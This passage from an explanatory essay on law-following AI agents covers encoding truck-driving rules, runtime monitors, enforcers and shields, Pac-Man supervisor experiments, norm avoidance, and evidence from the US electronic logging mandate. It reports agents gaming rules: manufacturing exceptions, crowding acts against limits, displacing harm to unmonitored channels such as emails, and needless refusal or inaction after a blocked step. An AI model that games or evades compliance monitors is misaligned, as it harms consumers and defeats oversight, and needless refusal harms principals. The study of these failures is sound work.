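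Models may be more useful for finding open questions than for answering them. A company could have several models encode Article 6.1 independently, run the programs on millions of invented records, and examine every record on which the programs disagree. This would probably soon turn up the driver with one extended day in the first week, one that crosses the boundary between the weeks, and two in the second. It might miss the question of rest taken in advance if all the programs relied on the same unstated assumption.

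### Laws drafted for computation

Legislators could remove many of these problems by changing how they write laws. Jespersen and colleagues want a computable law to have unambiguous wording and a clear list of the things it covers. It must be possible to comply with the law, and a program must be able to decide any case with reasonable time and memory. They also require *locality*, which would prevent one missing hour from causing an offence months later.

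The paper's redraft of Article 6.1 shows how hard this is. It caps daily driving at ten hours and allows it to exceed nine at most twice per week. This removes the awkward "however", but doesn't settle which week a day belongs to when it spans two. The paper's formal version of other articles treats a week as the time between two weekly rests, much as Wialon does. Using that definition here would settle the question, but it would also change the policy, because a driver who took weekly rests more often would be allowed more ten-hour days.

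They also discuss making the algorithm itself the law. This would end arguments about whether the code matches the text, but a person who objected to a result could only challenge the law itself, since no court could interpret it more sensibly. They add that few people could read such a law, though few can follow technical legal prose either. Formal drafting would not remove bad rules. The compensation chain would remain even after a perfect translation into code, though a legislature that tested the code before adopting it might notice the chain and choose a different rule.

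### Whether a learned policy escapes the problem

Most of the training methods described earlier still require someone to translate the law into code, even though the trained agent consults no written rules, because the penalty comes from an automaton or a theorem prover. If the automaton counts a boundary day in Monday's week, the agent learns to plan on that basis. The programmer's choice is then harder to find, because it is now part of the agent's learned behavior, and correcting it may require retraining.

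A language model that reads the regulation directly doesn't need someone to encode it first. Unlike the stopwatch automaton, it can also consider a rule's purpose, so it might recognise that nine hours of two-minute stops leave a driver exhausted. But each time it plans a week, it still has to decide which week the Sunday–Monday day counts towards. Unless it records its choice, it may pick Monday's week in one session and Sunday's in the next, and each plan may look reasonable alone. Over two weeks, the combined plans could contain five extended days, which only the most lenient reading allows.

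A developer can test for this by giving the model the same schedule in different words and checking whether the verdict changes. They can also have the model state its interpretation before it acts, then store that interpretation for later sessions. A lawyer could review and correct the stored interpretation, as with a rule in an engine.

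## Whether blocking each forbidden step is enough

Blocking is enough for the debt collector's call limit. A monitor that blocks the eighth call always leaves the agent a lawful option, which is not to dial. Blocking is also enough for any other set of prohibitions that the agent can obey by doing nothing. It can fail when the rules also require acts or when the agent cannot simply pause, and both conditions hold for a truck on a motorway.

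### A truck between two parking places

Suppose an agent decides when a truck driver stops. European rules require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. The driver has driven for four hours and 20 minutes, the next parking place is 25 minutes ahead, and the last one is five minutes behind. The truck could turn round and park with five minutes to spare on an ordinary road, but it cannot turn round on a motorway.

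| Driven since last break | Time to next parking place | Monitor that judges each step | Monitor that looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h 15 min, at a parking place | 30 min | allows driving on | requires the break here |
| 4 h 20 min | 25 min | allows driving on | too late |
| 4 h 30 min | 15 min | orders a stop on the motorway | too late |

Driving past the parking place was lawful, so the first monitor did not block it. By the time this monitor intervenes, the driver can only exceed the driving limit or stop on a motorway, which traffic law generally forbids. The second monitor adds the time driven to the time needed to reach the next parking place. At the parking place the driver passed, the sum was four hours and 45 minutes, which is over the limit, so under this monitor the driver would have taken the break there, 15 minutes before reaching the limit.

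Looking ahead with Agent-C's solver or Müller and Joosten's scheduling algorithm would not have helped, because neither has a map of parking places. The look-ahead must also reach far enough. TRAC's predictive monitor samples three steps ahead, and with one-minute steps it would warn the driver more than ten minutes after the last chance to park.

Article 12 of the regulation lets a driver in this position depart from the limits to reach a suitable stopping place, as far as needed to protect people, the vehicle or its load, provided that this does not endanger road safety. The driver must write down the reason by hand, no later than on arrival there. A monitor without this exception would be stricter than the law and more dangerous. With it, the monitor could let the driver continue for the remaining 15 minutes.

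However, an agent should not plan on using the exception. The European Court of Justice interpreted the same article of the previous regulation in *Bird* (1995), and held that a driver may not rely on the exception for reasons known before the journey began. An agent that has the route and a parking map before departure can foresee many shortfalls, so the exception is more useful for an unexpected traffic jam or a full car park.

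### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only *safety properties*. These are requirements for which every breach happens at an identifiable step and cannot be repaired later. Xiao and colleagues adapt his approach for ContrAgent.

To prevent an unlawful run, the monitor has to halt it at some step, and it can base that decision only on the trace so far. It must therefore halt every run that begins the same way, including any that would have turned out lawful. So the monitor can enforce a rule without stopping lawful runs only if every unlawful run reaches a step after which no continuation is lawful.

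"Never place an eighth call within seven days" passes this test, but "Confirm every refund eventually" does not, because the agent can always send the confirmation later. Xiao and colleagues prove that ContrAgent's live verdicts match its verdict on the finished trace if the contract's assumption holds and its guarantee is a safety property.

A deadline turns a duty into a safety property, but blocking forbidden steps is still not enough to enforce it. If a collector must send a notice within five days, the breach happens at an identifiable moment, when the fifth day ends without a notice. The monitor cannot block the passage of time, and halting the agent makes matters worse by preventing it from sending the notice.

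### Enforcers that cause acts

To enforce such a duty, a program must be able to perform the required act itself. François Hublet, David Basin and Srđan Krstić developed the theory for this in *Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022). Their enforcer can suppress some events and cause others. Which rules it can enforce depends on which events it controls. For a rule of the form "if *A* happens, *B* must happen", it must be able to suppress *A* or cause *B*.

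Enforcing data-protection law requires the power to cause actions as well as suppress them. If a company needs a person's consent to use their data, the enforcer has to suppress any use without consent, because it cannot create the consent itself. When a person asks the company to erase their data, the enforcer cannot suppress the request, so it has to cause the erasure. *Enforcing the GDPR* (2023) formalised a core of the regulation centred on people's rights over their data, and enforced it in web applications.

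*Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), written with Leonardo Lima and Dmitriy Traytel, extends the enforcer so that it can also act between events, when a deadline may fall. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) builds on this work.

The debt collector could use the same design. After the first contact, the enforcer starts a timer and prepares the notice. If the agent has not sent the notice by the morning of the fifth day, the enforcer sends it. Waiting until the last minute would give the agent more freedom but leave no time to recover if the mail server failed.

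Having the enforcer perform a required act itself works best when the act needs no judgement. A program can send a standard notice, but if the amount of the debt is wrong, the notice may break the law too. Erasing data is riskier because the enforcer cannot undo it if the request was forged. The enforcer should also check its own acts against the other rules, since a notice sent by text message could reach a consumer who has opted out of texts. For a duty that needs judgement, such as investigating a dispute, the enforcer can do little more than remind the agent or pass the case to a person before the deadline.

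An enforcer also cannot cause an act that the situation makes impossible. For example, it may be able to steer a truck into a parking place, but not if the truck passed the last one five minutes ago.

### Computing the dead ends in advance

A *shield* is a monitor that blocks an action if it could lead to a position with no lawful way out. Software computes these positions before the agent starts. In the simplest version, each state combines the situation in the world with the legally relevant history, and the computation works backwards from the breaches:

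1. Let *W*₀ be the set of all states in which the agent has not broken a rule.
2. Let *W*ₖ₊₁ contain each state in *W*ₖ that has at least one action whose every possible outcome is also in *W*ₖ.
3. Repeat the second step until the set stops shrinking. The agent can keep complying from exactly the states that remain.
4. During operation, allow an action only if all its possible outcomes are in this final set.

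For the truck, a state consists of the distance to the next parking place and the minutes driven since the last break. The first round removes the states in which the driver has reached 270 minutes and is still on the motorway. The second removes those with 269 minutes and at least two minutes to go, and so on backwards. The removal ends at the previous parking place, because there the driver can lawfully stop. In the final set, a truck *m* minutes from the next parking place has driven *x* minutes with

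*x* + *m* ≤ 270.

A driver 30 minutes from the next parking place may therefore continue only if he has driven for at most 240 minutes, and our driver had already driven for 255.

The computation needs a model that includes the parking places, the possible travel times and whether a space will be free. The model can leave out anything that does not affect compliance, such as the scenery or the agent's reasons for choosing a route. But a shield protects the agent only against outcomes in the model. If the map shows a parking place that closed last year, the shield may direct the driver past the last one that is open.

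The number of states also grows quickly. A ten-hour route in one-minute steps has 600 positions. Multiplying these by the 272 values of the break stopwatch gives 163,200 states, which an ordinary computer can search easily. Adding the weekly driving total multiplies the number by 3,362, to about 549 million, before the model includes traffic or the rules on daily and weekly rest.

A more cautious model can make the shield useless. If any stretch of motorway might close for five hours, no departure from a parking place is completely safe, so the shield will keep the truck parked forever, just as giving compliance strict priority kept Pac-Man on its starting square.

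Some shields instead allow an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state stays below a threshold. The designer then has to consider how these risks add up, since a 1% risk at each of 100 independent decisions gives about a 63% chance of at least one dead end. Under Article 12, the designer could plan for ordinary delays and rely on the exception for rare closures.

A shield also has to be recomputed when the law or the road network changes. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) instead checked each action as the agent ran, so that the rules could change during the run. Their experiments show the disadvantage of acting without look-ahead.

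### Avoidable traps in Pac-Man

The *normative supervisor*, the filter from Neufeld's Pac-Man tests, removes forbidden moves before a trained agent chooses. In tests in a maze with two ghosts, the agent ate about 1.74 ghosts per game and won 90.9% of games without the filter. With it, the agent ate 0.043 ghosts per game and won 90.7%, so blocking prevented almost all breaches and barely reduced the win rate.

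Neufeld and colleagues proved that the agent had no lawful move only when it was in a corridor or corner with a ghost on either side, or in a dead-end passage with a ghost at the entrance. The supervisor could not keep the agent out of these positions, because each move towards them was lawful.

They then tried to add look-ahead by hand. The agent can eat a ghost only after eating a power pellet, so one new rule banned the cells containing these pellets. A stricter version banned the whole area around each one.

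| Rules | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| No eating ghosts | 90.7% | 0.043 |
| Also no entering power-pellet cells | 13.9% | 0 |
| Also no entering the surrounding areas | 0% | 0 |

The strictest ban made winning impossible because it covered some of the food. Under the milder ban, the agent could still have won, but its training had not prepared it for the restriction. When the supervisor removed its preferred move, the next best was sometimes to stand still, and the agent stayed there until a ghost ate it. The banned cells also created four new dead ends where ghosts could trap it.

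The agent might have done better if it had learned to plan around the supervisor. In the larger maze of the training experiments, Neufeld found that an agent with both penalties and a supervisor ate 21 ghosts in 1,000 games, fewer than an agent with only one of them. The agent with both still got trapped sometimes, and the randomness of the game's ghosts may make a few of those traps unavoidable.

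Computing violations in advance does not by itself let an agent look ahead. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) built a table of the number of violations for every relevant combination of facts and action. The table took 484 milliseconds to build and cut training time by more than 99%, because the agent no longer had to run the theorem prover at each step. But it covers only violations in the current step. With such a table, a truck's agent could look up the driving limit faster and still drive past the last parking place before it reaches that limit.

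### When every option breaks a rule

Even a good shield cannot rule out every situation in which all available actions break a rule, since a road may close or two laws may conflict. A monitor that only blocks actions is no help then. If its automaton has entered a permanent "violated" state, it may reject every further action, including one that would limit the damage, such as sending an overdue notice.

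Many laws include fallback duties that apply after a breach. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) uses an example from data protection. A company must process personal data lawfully, and if it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase the data. A simple encoding of these rules in standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligations, becomes inconsistent once a breach has occurred. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a program using that encoding could derive a duty to do anything.

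Neufeld's supervisor handles a dead end by choosing the least bad option. The 2024 version counts the duties that each available action would violate and permits only the actions with the lowest count. She tested it on a simulated merchant carrying goods to market, whose only route led through a dangerous area. The rules forbade the merchant to enter dangerous areas, but if bandits attacked there, a fallback duty required the merchant to negotiate by giving up the goods.

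An agent trained with the same penalty for any unlawful step fought the bandits. Because the merchant was already in a forbidden place, fighting and surrendering the goods were both unlawful, but fighting let it keep the goods. Once the agent also counted violations, it surrendered, because fighting counted as two violations and surrendering as one. On another map, the agent entered a dangerous area because the way around passed through two others.

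The agent first minimises the expected number of unlawful steps over the whole journey, discounting later ones. It uses the number of violations in the current step only to break ties. When it plans ahead, a step that breaks five rules therefore counts the same as a step that breaks one.

Another weakness of counting is that the result depends on how someone has divided the law into rules. If an engineer encodes one duty as three rules, breaking it counts as three violations. For the truck, driving on and stopping on the motorway might each break one rule, so the count would favour neither, even though stopping there could kill someone.

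Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give each rule a weight and penalize the agent for every time step in which it suspends the rule. Their simulated cleaning robot had to keep rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200) and prevent injury to people (40,000). When it found a puddle that would damage it, it waited for the water to evaporate, for a penalty of about 3. When it found broken glass, it cleaned it up and accepted the damage, for a penalty of 200. Leaving the glass for even one step would have carried an expected penalty of about 5,001, because there was a one-in-eight chance a person would walk in.

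Penalizing violations by duration works for the truck. Even with equal weights, 15 minutes of excess driving adds a penalty of 15, while a 45-minute break on the motorway adds 45. A realistic weight for the danger of stopping there would widen the gap. However, someone has to choose the weights, and the planner needs the probability of every outcome of every action. At each step, the planner also has to select which rules to keep and which to suspend. Ten rules give 1,024 combinations for each ordinary action, and the planner's time and memory use grow exponentially with the number of rules.

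Neural networks can handle larger problems, but without a guarantee that the agent will choose the least serious breach. In their 2026 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues forbade Pac-Man to eat ghosts but also required it to eat one before its score reached 100. The requirement had priority, so the best possible result was one ghost eaten per game and no missed deadlines. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method, came close, eating 1.03 ghosts per game and missing the deadline in about 4% of games. Agents trained with deep Q-networks, another standard method, ate only 0.09 ghosts per game but missed the deadline in 41% of games, so they often kept the less important rule by breaking the more important one.

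## What agents do instead when a rule binds

A monitor that blocks the debt collector's eighth call doesn't change the agent's target. An agent that has to recover as much money as possible will turn to the best option the limit leaves open. That option may be harmless, such as a better repayment offer. But a rule that binds, meaning that it forbids something the agent would otherwise have done, can also have four unwelcome side effects:

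- *Norm avoidance.* Calls that a consumer has agreed to in advance do not count towards Regulation F's limits, so the agent could end every conversation by pressing for permission to call again.
- *Crowding.* The agent packs its acts against the edge of the window. Seven unanswered calls on Monday 3 August and seven more on Monday 10 August stay within the rolling limit.
- *Displacement.* The agent moves the harm to conduct that the rule does not count. After the seventh call, it sends a stream of emails.
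- *Needless inaction.* The agent holds back from lawful and useful acts. A consumer writes to ask for a call about a settlement, and the agent refuses because it has already placed seven calls that week.

### Exceptions of the agent's own making

Alcaraz introduces norm avoidance, which he noticed while testing his own rule-following agents, with an example from the COVID-19 lockdowns. Dog owners could go outside for walks, and some people adopted dogs partly for that reason. Someone who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it. The walks look the same in both cases, but the people differ in how they came to qualify for the exception.

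His example from reinforcement learning is a "vegan" Pac-Man that may not eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost next to it, which it may eat to protect itself. Because eating a ghost earns points, an agent trained to score points under this rule has a reason to walk up to orange ghosts. A monitor that checked only the acts of eating would find no violation.

Alcaraz's definition relies on three terms. A norm is *defeated* when an exception has switched it off. A step is *non-compliant* if it does what the norm forbids, whether or not an exception applies. It is a *violation* only if the norm is still in force. A non-compliant step under a defeated norm counts as norm avoidance unless the agent has an excuse, and there are two:

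- An outside cause defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and every other compliant path would have defeated it too.

As worded, the definition requires both excuses at once. Under it, a car that drives on the pavement to get past a completely blocked road would count as acting wrongly, though Alcaraz considers this behaviour correct. In his test cases, either excuse is enough.

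To apply the definition, the agent has to work out whether it caused the exception. During training it learns an estimate *Q*_D(*s*, *a*, *n*) for each state *s*, action *a* and norm *n*. The estimate is 0 if the norm will stay in force and −1 if an exception will defeat it. The agent is responsible for the exception if it chose *a* although some other action *x* was available with

*Q*_D(*s*, *x*, *n*) > *Q*_D(*s*, *a*, *n*).

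An agent is responsible if it steps closer to the orange ghost (value −1) when it could have stepped away (value 0). If every available move ends next to the ghost, all the values are −1 and the agent is not responsible. The estimate takes the lowest value along a path. If it added the values, a defeated norm would contribute another −1 at every step, and the agent would seem responsible merely because it took a longer route.

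The agent stores the result for later steps, so the remedy also depends on the agent's history. Whether Pac-Man may eat the ghost depends on how Pac-Man got into that position. In the *Bird* judgment, the court applied a similar test to truck drivers who rely on the emergency exception.

### Three orderings and six cases

Alcaraz builds the responsibility test into three ways of choosing an action. Each is an ordered list of criteria, and the agent uses a later criterion only to break ties on the earlier ones.

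- *Lex* minimises violations, then non-compliance under exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and then maximises reward.
- *Lex-C* (for "compliant") adds two criteria before reward. The agent reaches as many goals as possible, then minimises all non-compliance, including under exceptions it did not cause.
- *Lex-O* (for "opportunist") uses the same order as Lex-C but forgives some exceptions that the agent caused. The action that led to the exception must have been the best way to reach some goal without violations, and reaching that goal must not have depended on exploiting an exception of the agent's own making.

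He compared them with an agent that only maximises reward, in six small cases.

| Case | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is, and there is no detour. | Use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. The same, with a longer detour | Take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3. An energy agent may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. It could draw too little on purpose, then buy cheap energy to store. | Draw the optimal amount and don't buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
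| 4. The same, but drawing less also lets it share energy with neighbours, which is a second goal | Share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| 5. A tram may speed only when it is late. It could wait for more passengers, then speed. | Leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. The same at a busy stop, where serving more passengers is a second goal | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |
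| Correct | | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Lex fails in case 2 because an outside cause blocked the road. The agent is not responsible for the exception, so Lex's first two criteria don't distinguish the pavement from the detour, and Lex chooses the pavement for its higher reward. Under Lex-C, both routes reach the goal, but only the detour complies fully.

Lex-C also prevents needless inaction by putting reaching goals before full compliance. If full compliance came first, the car in case 1 would stay where it was.

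The disagreement in case 4 is about values. Sharing energy creates the exception that lets the agent buy, so Lex and Lex-C share but don't buy. Lex-O allows the exception because sharing served a goal of its own. Alcaraz prefers this result but accepts that others may not, and for those who don't, Lex-C gets all six cases right.

A weakness of the forgiveness in Lex-O, however, is that it depends on whether an action serves a listed goal, regardless of the reward that made the action attractive. If the designer lists "own a dog" as a goal, an agent that adopts a dog during a lockdown is allowed to go for walks, even if it would never have adopted the dog without the lockdown. The exceptions an agent can create for itself therefore depend on which goals the designer lists.

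To use the method, someone has to encode every norm and its exceptions so that software can check after each step whether a norm is defeated and whether the agent complied with it. Lex-C and Lex-O also need labels for the states in which the agent achieves each goal. No one has to specify in advance where the agent's actions will lead, because the agent learns this by trial and error.

The six cases are weak evidence that the method would work outside the laboratory. Each has at most nine states and a single norm, and every action has exactly one outcome. Alcaraz also derived the cases from the same factors as his definition, so Lex-O's perfect score mainly shows that the ordering works as he designed it. In a world with chance events, two routes will rarely have exactly the same probability of producing an exception, so the agent could be to blame for almost any choice under the responsibility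 test. He suggests a tolerance margin for such worlds, which would let the agent treat nearly equal actions as equal.

He leaves collaboration between agents for future work. Two agents could each create the exception that the other uses, much as two voice agents can split calls between them, and neither would be responsible for the exception it used.

### Truck drivers under electronic logging

Much better evidence exists on what people do when enforcement of a history-dependent rule suddenly becomes strict. American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working period, and they also have weekly limits. They used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, the federal government has required nearly all long-distance trucks to carry an electronic logging device that records driving time automatically. The limits stayed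 the same until 2020, so the first years come close to a test of stricter enforcement alone.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied the first months of the mandate. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, the researchers used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Their control group was eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier. If small carriers' behavior changed after the mandate and the control group's didn't, the mandate is a plausible cause.

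Hours violations at single-truck carriers fell by 43%, but their unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%. Scott and colleagues call this *offense displacement*, a criminology term for a shift from a monitored offense to an unmonitored one.

Crashes did not fall as the Department of Transportation had predicted in 2015, when it estimated that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reports that crashes rose by 11.6% among independent owner-operators and by 9% among carriers with two to 20 trucks. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that crashes at large carriers fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and that the study controlled for growth in the number of small carriers and their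 mileage.

Drivers' pay helps explain the pattern. *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (National Academies, 2024) explains that most long-distance drivers are paid by the mile. Waiting at a loading dock uses up the 14-hour period but usually earns them little or nothing. A driver who could once hide an extra hour of driving in a paper log now has to cover the same distance in less time. In earlier research, between 33% and 43% of long-distance drivers hauling produce or refrigerated goods out of Florida had schedules that they could not meet without speeding if they obeyed the hours limits. This is crowding as well as displacement, because drivers squeeze the trip into the permitted hours and speed to do it.

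The devices also leave room for misreporting. They measure only driving, so a driver can record hours at a dock as time off duty and save working hours for driving. Trucks from before the 2000 model year are exempt from the mandate. The University of Arkansas summary suggests studying whether some firms use old trucks to escape it, which would be norm avoidance. FMCSA, the federal agency for truck safety, confirmed in *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026) that it is keeping this exemption.

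The fall in hours violations is the best-supported of these findings. The National Academies report that one-truck carriers had violations in roughly 11% of inspections before enforcement and 6% afterwards. FMCSA's *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023), which uses a different measure and covers all carriers, gives a drop from 1.19% of inspections in December 2017 to about 0.77% four years later. It adds that many drivers say the devices have stopped dispatchers from pushing them to break the limits.

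The rise in unsafe driving is less certain. A critic quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* has seen speeding violations decrease, and credits fleet systems that show a truck's speed to the office. This may still fit the displacement theory, because those fleets monitor speed too. Federal data in FreightWaves' *DOT* show the share of drivers with speeding violations rising slightly, from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% through 2023, but there is no control group for that period.

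The effect on crashes is the least certain. Scott and colleagues report only that small firms' crashes did not fall relative to those of large firms and "may have increased". Their comparison removes influences that affect all carriers equally, but a change in the freight market could have affected small carriers more. Elking (*Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring*, 2022) applied a similar method to road deaths and also found no reduction and a possible increase. Later years are harder to interpret because the hours rules changed in 2020 and the government suspended them for some loads during the pandemic. The studies give good reason to doubt that the mandate delivered the expected safety gains, but weaker evidence that it made the roads more dangerous.

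### How far this carries over to machines

A debt collector's agent rewarded for each dollar it recovers is in a similar position to a driver paid by the mile. In both cases, stricter enforcement blocks one way of reaching the target but leaves the pressure to reach it unchanged. Byrd's trading agent may be a machine example, since other traders still lost heavily to it after it was trained against a spoofing detector.

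The trucking studies are evidence about strict detection, because a logging device records a breach but does not stop the truck. A hybrid monitor prevents the breach. This might displace even more conduct, because the agent can no longer break the rule occasionally when keeping it is very burdensome.

Another difference is that the safety regulator did not set the pay that put pressure on drivers, whereas a developer chooses the agent's reward or instructions and can change them when a side effect appears. But drivers vary, and some will slow down whatever their pay. Thousands of copies of one agent share a learned policy, so if one copy responds to the call limit by flooding consumers with emails, the others probably will too.

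Developers can measure displacement more easily than the trucking researchers could, because they can run the same agent through the same simulated weeks with and without the limit and attribute any difference in emails to the limit. The tests of Agent-C and ContrAgent compared agents with and without a monitor, but they measured compliance and completed tasks, not harm from conduct that no rule covered. Whether monitors displace harm in language-model agents is therefore still unknown.

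### What training, rule engines and monitors can do

Training is the approach most prone to norm avoidance, because trial and error can discover a profitable exception that nobody was looking for. Alcaraz's orderings are a remedy for trained agents, with the limits described above. A rule engine is vulnerable in a different way, because a planner can use its correct reports of when an exception applies to search for ways to trigger that exception. An engineer can prevent this by narrowing the exception, for example by ignoring any delay that the tram caused by waiting. That requires a record of causes as well as events, and it works only for methods that someone has foreseen.

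A monitor can check the trace for exceptions that began with the agent's own act. For example, it could detect that the collector's agent had asked in every conversation for permission to call. But the trace alone can't show whether the consumer would have given permission without being asked, and Alcaraz's test depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A monitor without a model of the world should therefore pass suspicious cases to a person instead of blocking them all.

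Crowding is easier to deal with. An engine or a monitor can use the dates it already stores to apply a second limit, such as two calls on any one day. Without such a limit, an exact engine may encourage crowding, because it reports how much of the agent's allowance is left. Müller and Joosten's scheduling algorithm, for instance, looks for the lawful plan with the most driving. A trained agent learns to leave a margin when overshooting a limit is a real risk, as it is for a truck in traffic, but training gives it no reason to do so if a call counter is always right.

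A monitor can detect displacement more easily than a rule engine because it already intercepts the agent's tool calls, so it can count emails and text messages together with telephone calls. A rule engine can do this only if someone has written a rule for emails and text messages. But each new limit can have side effects. FMCSA and the federal highway safety agency proposed speed limiters for heavy vehicles, which would have directly addressed displacement into speeding, but withdrew the proposal because they considered it dangerous to make trucks drive more slowly than the surrounding traffic.

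Training is a broader remedy because the reward can include a penalty for the harm itself. A penalty for each consumer complaint would cover every channel. But it would also give the agent a reason to discourage complaints, so the company would need to learn of them from a source the agent cannot influence.

Needless inaction affects all three approaches. The Pac-Man agent trained to put compliance strictly first stayed on its starting square. A rule engine with no record of a consumer's consent will forbid a call that the consumer asked for. Under ContrAgent, an agent sometimes gave up needlessly after a blocked action. O'Keefe and colleagues note that developers already must balance *overrefusal*, which makes a system less useful without making it safer, against *underrefusal*, which lets it do harm. In their military example, an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful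 target may endanger the soldiers who rely on it.

Inaction is easy to miss because it leaves no breach in the record. Developers can find it by including permitted tasks in their tests, as SOPBench does. After deployment, a company could have people regularly review a sample of the acts its agent refused to take.

### The worry about perfect enforcement

Some participants in the 2025 workshop on law-following AI raised the more basic objection that automatic compliance resembles perfect enforcement, which many laws were not written for. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research on what would happen if regulators replaced selective enforcement of the GDPR with comprehensive automated monitoring. Rarely enforced rules could suddenly have large effects, even where legislators never intended such aggressive enforcement. According to the proceedings, agents should probably not obey "perfectly", at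 least for many laws.

If a call about a settlement drops, a monitor that enforced the seven-day wait without exception would block the redial, although the law may excuse it, and the consumer would have to wait a week in the middle of a negotiation. Truckers made a similar complaint about the electronic logging mandate. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* reports a survey in which 78% of responding members of a truckers' association said they felt more pressure to drive when they thought it better to stop. The association's members are mostly the small operators whom the mandate affected most, so the figure may not represent all drivers, but the added pressure is a real drawback of a clock that drivers cannot pause when they see good reason to.

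One reply is that without built-in compliance, there may be very little enforcement. AI systems are opaque and increasingly common, so regulators may find it too expensive, or even impossible, to check what each one does. An agent that simply carries out its principal's wishes also lacks many of the reasons people have to obey the law, such as fear of prison and personal morality. The reply is strongest for agents that work for governments, because immunity and the prospect of pardons already make it hard to punish officials.

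Another reply is that people, unlike machines, have an interest in some freedom from enforcement. Alcaraz argues that a person has the right to adopt a dog even just to be allowed outside, and that a law against doing so would probably hurt genuine dog lovers. In his view, artificial agents have no such rights and should behave ideally as well as permissibly. This is persuasive when strictness burdens only the agent, but an agent acts for a person, who loses the settlement when the agent refuses to redial.

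Legislators can also adjust a rule once strict enforcement reveals how burdensome it is. FMCSA has introduced two pilot programmes to study whether giving drivers more control over their schedules improves safety. A company can't relax the law for its own agent, but it can avoid making the agent stricter than the law. For the dropped call, the monitor could allow one immediate redial, record the reason, and block further calls until the seven days are over.
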